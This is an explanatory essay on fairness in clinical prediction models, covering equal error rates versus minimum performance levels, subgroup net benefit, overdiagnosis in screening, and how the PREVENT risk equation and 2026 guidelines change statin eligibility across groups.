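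Requiring an AI to be equally accurate for two groups can harm the patients the requirement is meant to protect. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) describes an economic model in which this happens even though the groups differ only in how much it costs to improve the AI for them. The doctors in the model want both to help their patients and to be paid for using AI, so a single accuracy requirement distorts their decisions about when to use it.

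People who value equality for its own sake could accept levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that it can insult the disadvantaged group as well as fail to help it. For example, in 1971 the US Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them. Access was then equal because nobody could use the pools, but the city had shown that it would rather close them than let Black and white residents share them.

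Mittelstadt and colleagues allow exceptions. A college may have to cut the budget of its men's teams to fund women's teams fairly, and a developer might hold back a model until it works well enough for everyone. But detecting a man's cancer doesn't make a woman's cancer harder to detect, so they see no reason to detect fewer cancers in men.

### Minimum performance levels

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. If a hospital required the model to catch at least 75% of lung cancers in each group, the developers would have to flag more Black patients, but flagging fewer white patients would not help them meet the minimum. The model would catch 80% of cancers in white patients and 75% in Black patients, and the hospital would accept that gap.

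Developers can meet the minimum by giving each group its own threshold. Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this on the income data. As they raised the minimum share of positive decisions, the disadvantaged group's share rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. Overall accuracy was lower than ordinary fairness methods achieve for the same gap between the groups. Someone also has to choose the minimum, and Mittelstadt and colleagues want that choice to depend on how much harm each error does in the setting concerned.

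A better model could reach the minimum without extra false alarms, but changing the training method rarely produces a better model. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested training methods that focus on the worst-served patients, using models that predict hospital deaths, long stays and readmissions. With few exceptions, none did better for every group than ordinary training on all patients. Without better data or a better test, developers may only be able to change the threshold.

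### Rawls's difference principle

Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, bases his approach on the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society. Levelling down does nothing for those people, so the principle gives no reason to do it. Rawls wrote about society as a whole, but Buijsman thinks the principle should also guide companies and other organisations, because their decisions shape society.

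On this view, developers should concentrate on the error that does the most harm and choose the model that leaves the worst-off group with the highest welfare. Buijsman would accept somewhat fewer correct diagnoses overall if the worst-off patients got better care. He would reject a model that was 99% accurate for well-off patients and no better than chance for the worst-off, even if it made more correct diagnoses in total.

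Buijsman expects missed cases to do more harm than false alarms when an AI system diagnoses lung cancer. After a false alarm, doctors can order an independent test before starting chemotherapy. After a missed case, they may rule out cancer and lose time testing for other diseases. He presents this as speculation that needs data on patients' health, and he limits it to cases where treatment doesn't follow directly from the AI's prediction. He also expects the balance to vary, since delay matters less with a slow-growing disease.

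Buijsman's conclusion that developers should aim for equal false negative rates doesn't follow from the difference principle. In the two-group example, equalising the rates would do group A more harm than good, so the principle would count against it if group A were the worst-off group.

Buijsman's example of mortgage lending shows the same danger. A model adjusted for fairness approved 165% more applications from Black applicants, but the overall rate of false positives, meaning loans to people who could not repay them, rose by 362%. Buijsman thinks the resulting debts may well have left Black applicants worse off as a group.

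### Counting the disease a group already has

A hospital that wants to put the worst-off group first has to know which group that is, and ordinary net benefit can't show this. If the hospital treats nobody, there are no true or false positives, so net benefit is zero in every group, whether half its members have the disease or all of them are healthy.

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct this by restoring a term that the ordinary formula leaves out. They start from the average utility of the n people in a group, where a, b, c and d are the utilities of a true positive, a false positive, a false negative and a true negative:

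average utility = (a × true positives + b × false positives + c × false negatives + d × true negatives) / n

The false negatives are all the people with the disease minus the true positives, and the true negatives are all the people without it minus the false positives. At the best threshold t, the harm of a false positive, d − b, equals (a − c) × t / (1 − t). Substituting all this gives:

average utility = d − (d − c) × prevalence + (a − c) × net benefit

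The first term is the utility the group would have if nobody had the disease. The second subtracts the harm the disease would do if nobody treated it, and the third adds the utility gained by using the model. Researchers who compare models within one group can drop the first two terms, because they are the same for every model. But the second term differs between groups whenever prevalence does.

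Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues then set the utility of a healthy, untreated person to 1 and that of an ill, untreated person to 0. The formula becomes:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

Here λ (lambda) is (a − c) / (d − c), the share of the disease's harm that treatment removes. It is 1 for a complete cure and 0 for a useless treatment. In the earlier drug example, treatment raised a sick person's utility from 60 to 79, and a healthy person's utility was 100, so λ is 19/40, or 0.475.

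If researchers don't have these utilities, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest setting λ to the proportion by which treatment reduces the risk of a bad outcome from the disease. For example, if 50 of every 100 untreated patients die of the disease but only 40 of every 100 treated patients do, λ is 10/50, or 0.2.

The table applies the formula to the two-group example, with a 5% threshold and a λ of 0.475.

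| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 3.6% | 6.8% |
| False negative rate with the model | 44% | 12% |
| Net benefit if nobody is treated | 0 | 0 |
| Net benefit with the model | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Subgroup net benefit if nobody is treated | 0.964 | 0.932 |
| Subgroup net benefit with the model | 0.969 | 0.947 |

Group B is worse off because it has nearly twice as much disease and the drug removes less than half of the harm, although its lower false negative rate and higher net benefit make it look better served. Someone who compares false negative rates would want to help group A, while someone who compares subgroup net benefit would want to help group B. However, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* that adding the scores across groups can mislead if untreated disease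 does more harm in one group than in another.

### Referring people at risk of diabetes

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues first applied the measure to type 2 diabetes, which is three to five times as common in minority ethnic communities in the UK. They used records of 477,558 people aged 40 to 70 from UK Biobank, a health study. Their model predicted each person's risk of developing diabetes within five years, so that doctors could refer those at 15% or more to a diet and exercise programme. They set λ at 0.58 because such a programme had reduced new cases by 58%.

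The table gives subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people. A score of 10,000 would mean that diabetes did the group no harm at all.

| Ethnic group | Nobody referred | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

The Asian group gained most, with a benefit equivalent to 55 fewer cases of diabetes per 10,000 people. The gap between the Asian and white groups narrowed by 48, from 421 to 373 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). Narrowing it did not require making anyone worse off. More people in the Asian group were at high risk, so more of them stood to gain from a referral.

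This model included ethnicity. Without it, the model underestimated Asian patients' risk and missed more of their cases, so the group lost 32 of the 55 points it had gained. Referring a random 5% of people would have harmed both groups, but a hospital that tracked only the gap between them might have counted it as a success, because it would have harmed the white group more and so also narrowed the gap, by 25 points.

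These gains were calculated, since no doctor used the model to refer anyone. The calculation assumes that the programme works equally well in every ethnic group, and the Asian group had only about 10,000 members.

### Lung scans when places are limited

Diabetes referrals involved no conflict between groups because places were unlimited, so referring an Asian patient didn't take a place from a white patient. The researchers could therefore look for the best decisions in each group separately. The whole population's score is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by their size, so raising the worst-off group's score without lowering another's also raises the population's score.

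A limit on places changes this, as Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues show with lung cancer screening. They used 480,488 UK Biobank records to predict who would develop lung cancer within six years, and divided people into fifths by how deprived their area was. They set the threshold for a scan at 1.5%, which means accepting about 66 unneeded scans to find one cancer. They set λ at 0.20, an estimate of how much screening reduces deaths from lung cancer.

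Without a limit, the model selected about 4.8% of people for a scan. The score of the most deprived fifth rose by 5.0 per 10,000, from 9,933 to 9,938, and the scores of the other fifths rose slightly. The gap between the most and least deprived fifths narrowed from 42 to 38.

The researchers then supposed that there were enough scans for only 3% or 1% of people. With scans for 3%, a hospital would get the most total benefit by raising the threshold for everyone until only 3% qualified. It would do the most for the most deprived fifth by keeping their threshold closer to 1.5% and raising everyone else's further. A person from a deprived area might then get a scan while someone at higher risk from a richer area did not.

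The table compares these two extremes. The last row follows from the other two because the most deprived fifth makes up 20% of the population.

| Change when the most deprived fifth comes first | Scans for 3% | Scans for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Most deprived fifth, per 10,000 of its members | +4.2 | +2.8 |
| Whole population, per 10,000 people | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Other four fifths, per 10,000 of their members | about −2.1 | about −1.6 |

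Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues call the loss in total benefit very small and the gain for the most deprived fifth relatively large. But the two figures refer to populations of different sizes. The other four fifths contain four times as many people, so together they lose about twice as much as the most deprived fifth gains. The total loss of 0.8 per 10,000 is also large compared with what screening achieves, since even without a limit the scores of the five fifths rise by only about 2 per 10,000 on average.

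A hospital can set thresholds anywhere between the two extremes. It could also pay for more scans, and if it had enough for the 4.8% who qualify, it would no longer have to choose between prioritizing the most deprived fifth and maximizing the total.

### More false alarms for the group in need

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling up will cause more false positives in disadvantaged groups, and they ask hospitals to pay for the extra follow-up. Whether levelling up helps those groups depends on why the model misses their cases. If the model underestimates their risk, as in the imaginary lung cancer example, flagging more of their members corrects the mistake and is worth the extra false alarms.

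If the predicted risks are accurate, a minimum performance level can do serious harm. Suppose the hospital in the two-group example had to catch at least 80% of cases in each group. It already catches 88% in group B, but to reach 80% in group A it would have to treat about 440 more people with a 2% risk. Treating them would catch about 9 more cases and cause 431 more false alarms, which together are as bad as about 23 missed cases. Group A's subgroup net benefit would fall from 0.969 to about 0.962, lower than if the hospital treated nobody.

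Subgroup net benefit guards against this by subtracting the harm of false alarms from the score of the group that suffers them. A minimum for subgroup net benefit would therefore be safer than a minimum for the share of cases caught. As another safeguard, Baumann suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group that rules out levelling down.

A change meant to help a group can also expose that group to extra interventions. This happened with UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infections in young children, when its developers removed race as a factor and added the child's history of infections and how long the fever had lasted. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* reports that the new version came closer to detecting the same share of infections in Black children as in other children. Among 112 Black children, it recommended a catheter,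 an uncomfortable way to collect urine, for 27 who would not have needed one under the old version, and it no longer recommended one for 7 others. Yet expected utility hardly changed, and the difference in utility between the groups did not narrow significantly. The paper based utility on the cost of care, so it may have given the children's discomfort too little weight.

### Who is worst off, and how much others should give up

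Buijsman takes the worst-off patients to be the poorest rather than the sickest, because Rawls was concerned with people's overall position in society. Subgroup net benefit instead ranks groups by how much harm they suffer from one disease. In lung screening, both approaches identify the same group as worst off, since the most deprived fifth also has the most lung cancer. For a disease that is more common among richer people, prioritizing the group with the lowest score would move scans away from the poor.

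A group's average also hides differences between its members. The hospital in the earlier example has room for only 400 of the 800 people with a 10% risk. If it put the worst-off group first, it would give all 400 places to group B, whose score would still be lower than group A's. The 200 people in group A with a 10% risk would get nothing, although they are as likely to be ill as anyone in group B. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) makes this objection to rules that help only the group with the lowest average. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (Rigobon, 2023) describes such a rule as Rawlsian between groups but utilitarian within them. Using smaller groups would reduce the problem, but estimates for them would be less reliable.

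Strict priority for the worst-off group also puts no limit on what everyone else must give up. In lung screening, a hospital that fully followed this rule would treat a benefit to the most deprived fifth as worth at least twice the same benefit to other people. That may be defensible because the most deprived have worse health and fewer resources, but the rule would require the same choice even if it meant treating their benefit as worth a hundred times as much.

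*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) studies a less demanding rule, proportional fairness, which compares percentage gains and losses. Suppose moving some scans would raise the number of cancers found in a poor district from 4 to 5, a gain of 25%. The rule would allow the move if the number found in a rich district fell from 10 to 8, a loss of 20%, but not if it fell to 7, a loss of 30%. The study proves that this rule limits how many true cases a health service gives up for fairness. But the rule counts only the cases found, so a service using it would still have to weigh false alarms separately.

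## The view that harming healthy people weighs more than missing disease

Putting the worst-off group first usually means flagging more of its members, many of whom are healthy. Some doctors and ethicists think medicine already flags healthy people too readily. Contrary to long-standing medical habit, they hold that injuring a healthy person is worse than failing to prevent an equal injury from disease. They conclude that a health service needs an especially good reason to test or treat people who may be healthy.

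### The habit of assuming illness

When evidence is thin or conflicting, doctors, like judges and juries, tend to choose the decision whose error seems less harmful. In *Decision rules, types of error, and their consequences in medical diagnosis*, the sociologist Scheff (1963) argued that this choice rests largely on moral standards and that the rule doctors follow can do harm. As White and Nanan (2003) explain in *Clinical Decision Making Part I*, the rule Scheff described is that doctors consider it worse to call a sick person well than to call a well person sick. Criminal courts, by contrast, consider it worse to convict one innocent person than to free many guilty ones.

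White and Nanan illustrate the rule with a 1945 study of 1,000 schoolchildren, 611 of whom had already had their tonsils removed. Doctors examined the other 389 and recommended the operation for 174. Different doctors then examined the 215 children whose tonsils had seemed normal and recommended it for 99. A third group recommended it for nearly half of the rest. By then, well over 90% of the children had either lost their tonsils or been told they should. A slight preference for intervening can have a large effect when doctors examine the same people repeatedly, and the same could happen with a model that repeatedly rescores the same patients.

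White and Nanan also cite a survey of 14,867 X-ray films in which readers wrongly reported tuberculosis 1,216 times and missed 24 active cases. They conclude that the readers found a false alarm about 50 times more acceptable than a missed case. That doesn't follow, because the ratio of false alarms to missed cases also depends on how many of the people X-rayed were healthy.

Software can reproduce the habit. *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* (2021) tested programs that tell people how urgently they need care. The programs overstated the urgency in 34% of evaluations and understated it in 9%. They treated cases suitable for self-care as emergencies 25% of the time, while members of the public did so 4% of the time. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) describe the pressure on a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule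 is a harmless cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as probable cancer. Agreeing with the tool may lead to unnecessary care. Overruling it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking blame if the tool was right.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

A surgeon who removes a healthy thyroid has injured the patient, while a doctor who misses a thyroid cancer has failed to stop a disease from injuring the patient. Many ethicists think the first is worse even if both patients end up equally badly off. Philosophers often test this idea with trolley problems, and *Medical ethics and the trolley Problem* (Andrade, 2019) traces these to a 1967 discussion by Philippa Foot.

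*Overdiagnosis, ethics, and trolley problems* (Carter, 2017) applies trolley problems to medicine. In one, a runaway tram will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. About 90% of people find it acceptable to divert the tram. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the tram's path, and only about 10% find that acceptable. Almost everyone also rejects a surgeon killing a passer-by to give the victim's organs to five dying patients. Each of these actions kills one person and saves five, so people who judge them differently must care about more than the outcome.

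These reactions support restraint less than they seem to. The surgeon needs the passer-by's organs, but a screening programme doesn't need false alarms to find cancers. A false alarm is a side effect, as is the death of the worker on the side track, and most people accept that death. Carter also points out that the wording and order of the questions affect people's answers, and that ethicists disagree about whether such intuitions justify anything.

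Giving extra weight to harms that doctors cause can also work against the patient. In the earlier drug example, treatment did 1 unit of harm to a healthy person and 19 units of good to a sick one, which gave a threshold of 5%. Counting the harm twice raises the threshold to about 9.5%, and counting it three times, to about 14%. At 14%, the hospital in the two-group example would treat nobody. It would spare 720 people an unneeded drug but leave another 80 sick people untreated. All 800 had a 10% risk, so they could expect to be better off with the drug.

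Refusing patients a statin doesn't seem to respect them. The passer-by would die for other people's benefit, whereas the possible harm and benefit of a statin both fall to the patient, who can decide whether to take it. The distinction between causing and allowing harm matters more when people haven't agreed to the risk or don't know about it.

### Approaching people who feel well

Screening often involves people who never asked for help. The epidemiologists Cochrane and Holland argued in 1971 that this changes what a doctor owes them (quoted in *Testing Treatments*, Evans, Thornton and Chalmers, 2011). In their view, when a patient asks a doctor for help, the doctor does the best possible and isn't to blame for gaps in medical knowledge. But a doctor who initiates screening should have conclusive evidence that it can change the course of the disease for a significant proportion of the people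 screened.

Sackett (1987), another epidemiologist, gave two reasons for caution. Finding a disease before it causes symptoms takes healthy time away from the patient. Early detection also makes survival look better even when the treatment is worthless. Suppose a child will die of a tumour at age three whatever doctors do. If they find it at two, the child survives one year after diagnosis. If they find it at six months, the child survives two and a half years, although the date of death is the same.

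Japan's screening for neuroblastoma, a rare childhood cancer, shows how misleading survival figures can be. The country began screening babies at six months in 1985 without first running a trial. In the first three years, doctors diagnosed more than 337 infants, and 97% were alive in 1990. But Evans and colleagues report that 20 years later there was no evidence of fewer deaths. Screening had mostly found slow-growing tumours, some of which would have disappeared by themselves, while fast-growing tumours tended to show up between tests. Trials in Canada and Germany involving about three million children found no benefit, and some children had surgery or chemotherapy they didn't need. Japan stopped screening in 2004.

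Some screening clearly does more good than harm. A few drops of a newborn's blood can reveal phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that causes irreversible brain damage unless the baby has a special diet.

Asking for better evidence is different from giving false positives more weight. Suppose a study estimates a model's net benefit at 0.004, but the true value could plausibly be between −0.002 and 0.010. Someone who decides by expected benefit would use the model, because it will probably help. Cochrane and Holland would wait for a larger study, even though some people might miss useful treatment in the meantime.

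Their argument applies to some prediction models more than others. A sepsis alert concerns patients who have already come to a hospital for care. A program that searches the records of people who feel well and invites those at high risk for tests is much closer to screening. Capurro, Coghlan and Pires (2022), in *How data can help prevent overdiagnosis*, warn that the growing use of digital technology in screening could increase overdiagnosis. Even an invitation can burden people, because those who decline may keep wondering whether they made the right choice, as Evans and colleagues note.

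### When the diagnosis itself does harm

A diagnosis can harm a person before any treatment begins. *Increased absenteeism from work after detection and labeling of hypertensive patients* (1978) followed steelworkers after they learned through workplace screening that they had high blood pressure. Their absence from work rose by 5.2 days a year, or 80%, compared with 9% for employees in general. Among workers who hadn't known about their condition, absence rose whether or not they started treatment. Johnston, Gibson and colleagues (1984) found that employees with high blood pressure later earned $1,093 less than their coworkers, although their incomes had been similar in the year before screening. The researchers asked for the result to be checked elsewhere.

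Later research doesn't clearly confirm the effect on work. *Quantifying the psychological and behavioural consequences of a diagnostic label* (Sims, Michaleff and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 studies of screening for conditions other than cancer. Four measured absence from work or school, and together they showed no significant change. Anxiety rose just after a diagnosis, often to a level that would concern a clinician, but it generally fell below that level within three months. Few studies followed people for longer. *Consequences of a Diagnostic Label* notes that a diagnosis can also help people by explaining their health problems or giving them access to support.

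The steelworkers did have high blood pressure, so any harm from the diagnosis fell on true positives, and a calculation that counts only the harm to false positives would omit it. Suppose that in the drug example, being told of a high risk does everyone 1 unit of harm, as much as the side effects do. The harm of flagging a healthy person then rises from 1 to 2 and the benefit of flagging a sick one falls from 19 to 18, so the threshold doubles from 5% to 10%.

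Some doctors want to stop making certain diagnoses. Johnstone, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *De‐diagnosing chronic lymphocytic leukaemia*, argue that the current criteria for this blood cancer give some people a distressing diagnosis without any benefit. Allen writes about his own experience of the diagnosis. They consider alternatives such as deliberately not investigating and withdrawing a diagnosis already made.

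### Patients who never learn that they were harmed

An overdiagnosed woman has treatment and stays well, so she and her doctor reasonably think that screening saved her life. Carter thinks many people wrongly believe this, and that being honest with the public about overdiagnosis could distress them by suggesting that they suffered for nothing. She wants health services to support them.

Doctors get misleading feedback because patients may complain or sue over a missed cancer but thank them for an unneeded operation. In *You can't test your way to health*, Welch argues that grateful survivors help to promote screening even though many of their cancers would never have harmed them.

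Overdiagnosis can be seen only in figures for whole populations. MDedge reports on a study of lung scans in Taiwan, where doctors found an extra 12.1 early-stage cancers per 100,000 people. If the scans were catching dangerous tumours early, late-stage cancers should have become less common, but their rate hardly changed, from 18.7 to 19.3. A rise in diagnoses doesn't by itself establish overdiagnosis. In a separate commentary, *Overdiagnosis*, Carter (2017) insists that researchers also need data on the benefits and harms of being diagnosed.

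AI could make overdiagnosis worse. Pathologists often disagree about whether an early lesion is cancer, and a model trained on their judgements learns to find what they call cancer, whether or not it would ever cause harm. Healthcare IT News summarises an argument by the dermatologist Adewole Adamson and the physician H. Gilbert Welch that faster, cheaper analysis will lead doctors to examine more tissue from more patients, creating more chances for overdiagnosis. Adamson and Welch suggest training models to recognise a category between "cancer" and "not cancer", because disagreement among pathologists is a hopeful sign for the patient. *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare* similarly suggests that models for breast cancer predict invasive cancer separately from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that sometimes never spreads.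 Some models don't distinguish the two, and doing so could reduce overtreatment.

Interpretations of the Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening differ. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the paper cites as a sign of real benefit. But a harmless cancer could also be small and confined to the breast. The rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, was only about 0.2 per 1,000 lower with AI, so screening found roughly seven extra cancers for each interval cancer avoided. Some of the rest of these extra cancers might have become dangerous later, so the trial can't yet show how many were overdiagnosed.

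Broader definitions of disease can hide the problem too. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with a disease die of it. If doctors widen the definition to include 100 more people with a mild form that kills nobody, the death rate falls from 20% to 10% without anyone living longer. Heath calls such progress an illusion in *Overdiagnosis*. *The Impact of Definitions of Disease on Overdiagnosis* (Tikkinen, Halme and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to widen access to treatment without turning healthy people into patients.

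### Weighing many small harms against a death

People who agree on the harms might still disagree about whether to add them up. Breast screening is a good test case because it prevents a few deaths and causes many lesser harms. The table shows two sets of figures, converted to rates per 1,000 women.

| Per 1,000 women screened | Carter (over 20 years) | Evans and colleagues (over 10 years) |
|---|---|---|
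| Breast cancer deaths avoided | 4 | 0.5 |
| Women overdiagnosed | 19 | 5 |
| Women with a false alarm | Not included | 100 |
| Overdiagnoses per death avoided | About 5 | 10 |

Suppose a woman considers overdiagnosis a tenth as bad as dying of breast cancer, and a false alarm a thousandth as bad. On Carter's figures, the 19 overdiagnoses are as bad as 1.9 deaths, and it would take about 2,100 false alarms, more than two for every woman, to cancel out the remaining benefit, so screening is clearly worthwhile. On the figures from Evans and colleagues, the overdiagnoses are as bad as 0.5 deaths and the false alarms as bad as another 0.1, which together slightly outweigh the benefit of 0.5 deaths avoided. She should accept screening on Carter's figures and decline it on the others, so people with the same values can still disagree about screening.

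Some philosophers reject this arithmetic because they think no number of minor inconveniences can outweigh a death. On their view, it would be wrong to let someone die to spare a million people a headache. If they are right, false alarms that cause only worry and an extra scan could never justify stopping a programme that saves lives. Carter thinks intuitions like this may explain why people accept so much overdiagnosis. People's reluctance to injure someone who is well supports restraint, but their reluctance to trade a life for many small harms counts against it.

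Advocates of restraint can reply that some harms are serious. An overdiagnosed woman may lose a breast, and treatment for a harmless prostate cancer can leave a man incontinent or impotent. Unneeded treatment can also kill. Carter reports that among 10,000 men invited to screening for a weakened, swollen aorta, the body's main artery, about 46 avoid death from a rupture over 13 to 15 years. Another 176 begin lifelong monitoring they don't need, and 37 of these have unnecessary surgery, from which one or two die. Even if a death caused by doctors counts as ten times as bad as a death from disease, the 46 deaths avoided outweigh the one or two caused, so the case against this programme must also rest on the monitoring and the other operations.

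Before screening, nobody knows who will benefit and who will be harmed. By Carter's figures, each woman has a 4 in 1,000 chance of avoiding death from breast cancer and a 19 in 1,000 chance of overdiagnosis. She is choosing between risks to herself, so the decision is much less like a trolley problem. Welch and Black conclude that patients need to know how large the trade-off is. If a woman consents to screening without that information, her consent doesn't answer the objection that doctors are exposing healthy people to harm.

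### Objections to restraint

One objection to this view is that doctors have a duty to treat their patients, which makes failing to act wrong in itself. If a doctor ignores clear signs of meningitis, nobody would accept the excuse that the disease did the harm. The distinction between causing and allowing harm therefore matters little once a patient has asked for help. The objection is weaker for healthy people whom a health service approaches first. It also doesn't require doctors to do every possible test. *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* explains that under German law, doctors are expected to meet the recognised medical standard and are judged by what they knew at the time.

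Supporters of expected benefit object instead that giving extra weight to harm to healthy people counts that harm twice. Net benefit already subtracts false positives, and if each one is worse than people thought, the threshold should rise. This is right about false positives but not about overdiagnosis, because net benefit counts an overdiagnosed patient as a true positive. In an earlier example, a model with a 5% threshold produced 60 true positives and 300 false positives per 1,000 people, for a net benefit of 0.044. If 15 of the 60 were overdiagnosed, counting them as false positives would reduce the net benefit to 0.028. Even that figure may be too high, since overdiagnosis often does more harm than a false alarm.

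Intervening less could also worsen the neglect of some groups. In the two-group example, if the threshold were raised until nobody qualified, group B, which already has more disease, would lose three times as much net benefit as group A. Some groups also need more detection, such as the Black patients and patients on Medicaid whose disease the chest X-ray models missed more often. Carter accepts that cutting back a programme will leave a few people worse off, and asks health services to say so publicly and make sure those people get the best treatment.

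Unneeded tests can take appointments from sick people. The physician Sumant Ranji makes this point about diagnostic AI in a comment on a 2026 study of diagnostic delays during a trial of a multi-cancer blood test. A faster diagnosis for one patient may delay diagnosis for everyone else. Groups that already wait longest for care could be harmed most by these delays, so reducing unneeded tests might help them if the freed appointments go to people with symptoms.

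### Comparing groups on unneeded care

A fairness check that covers only missed cases can overlook a group that gets too much care. *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a 2026 review of thyroid cancer, cites estimates that in regions with well-funded health care, almost half of cases in men and more than 80% of cases in women may be overdiagnosed. A hospital that compared only its rates of missed thyroid cancer in men and women might conclude that it served women well, even if most of the women it diagnosed had a disease that would never have harmed them.

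Comparing false positive rates as well would not reveal this, because overdiagnosed patients count as true positives. The rate also gives every false alarm equal weight, whether it leads to a second look at a scan or to an operation. Someone who takes this view should instead count the unneeded tests, drugs and operations per 1,000 members of each group, and include estimates of overdiagnosis.

A higher count of unneeded treatments isn't necessarily unfair. In the two-group example, group B gets three times as many as group A, but everyone treated has a risk high enough to justify the drug. The count would matter more if the hospital equalized the false negative rates, because a report on missed cases alone would show fewer missed cases in group A but omit the roughly 576 extra unneeded treatments.

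Counting overdiagnosis by group is harder because nobody can identify which patients were overdiagnosed. Researchers have to look for a rise in early diagnoses in the group without a matching fall in advanced disease or deaths, as they did with the Taiwanese lung scans. In a small group, a few more or fewer deaths can change the result, so a hospital may not be able to tell whether the group is getting too much care or too little.

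## Whether smaller gaps in error rates lead to better outcomes

People who want equal error rates expect patients to gain when a model misses the same share of cases in every group, while people who go by expected benefit think patients gain only if more of them end up on the right side of the threshold. Some recent changes to medical formulas, most of which removed race, help to compare these expectations because they moved missed cases and false alarms from some groups to others.

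### Statins and the switch to PREVENT

From 2013, US guidelines had doctors estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke with the Pooled Cohort Equations, which took race and sex into account. The guidelines recommended a statin at a risk of 7.5% or more. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026) report in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* that the equations overestimate today's risks by 40% to 80%. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced a replacement called PREVENT, which draws on data from more than 3 million adults, includes kidney function and leaves out race.

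*Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses a national health survey of 7,765 participants to estimate how statin eligibility would change if doctors switched to PREVENT but kept the old thresholds. The number of adults who take a statin or qualify for one would fall from 81.8 million to 67.5 million. Only four people in the sample, representing about 37,000 nationally, would newly qualify.

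Many people who qualify for a statin don't take one, so the researchers expected about 5.8 million fewer people to be on the drug. Over ten years, that would mean 77,000 more heart attacks and strokes, or 107,000 including the effect of fewer prescriptions for blood pressure drugs. It would also mean 57,800 fewer new cases of diabetes, a side effect of statins.

Whether this would be a bad result depends on how much harm statins do. If 7.5% is the right threshold and the drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes, as Diao and colleagues assumed, treating 100 people for ten years does as much harm as about 1.9 of these events. Taking 5.8 million people off statins would then avoid harm equal to about 108,000 events, more than the 77,000 it would cause. But if the right threshold is 3%, it would avoid harm equal to only about 43,000 events and so do more harm than good.

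The share of adults eligible for a statin would fall by 9.9 percentage points among Black adults and 8.0 points among white adults. Yet the projected share who would have an extra heart attack or stroke was about the same, at 0.062% of Black adults and 0.065% of white adults. Men would lose eligibility more than twice as often as women, and the share with an extra event would be about twice as high among men.

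These projections assume that PREVENT's estimates are correct. In its validation data, observed risk rose by 1.26 points for each point of predicted risk among Black adults and by 1.06 points among white adults. If that holds near the threshold, a predicted risk of 5% means a real risk of about 6.3% for Black adults and 5.3% for white adults. The projection would then underestimate the number of additional heart attacks and strokes among Black adults.

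The difference in effect between men and women may also vary between clinics. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* covers 36,430 primary care patients at Vanderbilt who were not taking statins. The equations reduced the number eligible for statins by 78% overall and by 83% among women.

### New thresholds in 2026

James Diao argued for changing the formula and the thresholds together. In Harvard Medical School's *What Will the New Cardiovascular Risk Calculator Mean for Patients?*, he warned that updating only the formula could change the recommended care of millions of Americans. US heart associations changed both in their March 2026 guideline. The table combines the guideline's advice, as Khan and Eaton summarise it in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, with the matching ranges of the old equations from Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle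 (free trial)* (2026).

| Risk group | Old equations | PREVENT | Advice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 5% | Below 3% | Healthy habits; a statin is reasonable at ages 30 to 59 if 30-year risk is at least 10% or LDL cholesterol is 160–189 mg/dL |
| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% | Consider a statin after discussing it with the patient |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% | Start a statin |
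| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | Start a high-intensity statin |

Lowering the main threshold from 7.5% to 5% nominally raises the number of false positives accepted per true case from about 12 to 19. But if the old equations overestimated risk by 40% to 80%, a predicted 7.5% meant a real risk of about 4% to 5%, so the two thresholds are close in practice. The guideline also cites trials in which the benefits of statins exceeded the potential harms at ten-year risks of 3% or more.

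Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, estimated the effect on each group. They first considered only the firm recommendation, which starts at 5%, then added the weaker advice that a statin is "reasonable" for some people at lower risk. The table shows their results beside the 2024 projection, as percentage-point changes in the share of adults who take a statin or qualify for one.

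| | PREVENT with the old threshold | 2026 guideline, firm recommendation | 2026 guideline, including weaker advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | −7.6 | −1.6 | +11.6 |
| Black | −9.9 | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| White | −8.0 | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Hispanic | −5.1 | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian | −6.6 | −0.9 | +11.0 |
| Men | −10.9 | −4.0 | +11.7 |
| Women | −4.5 | +0.6 | +11.4 |

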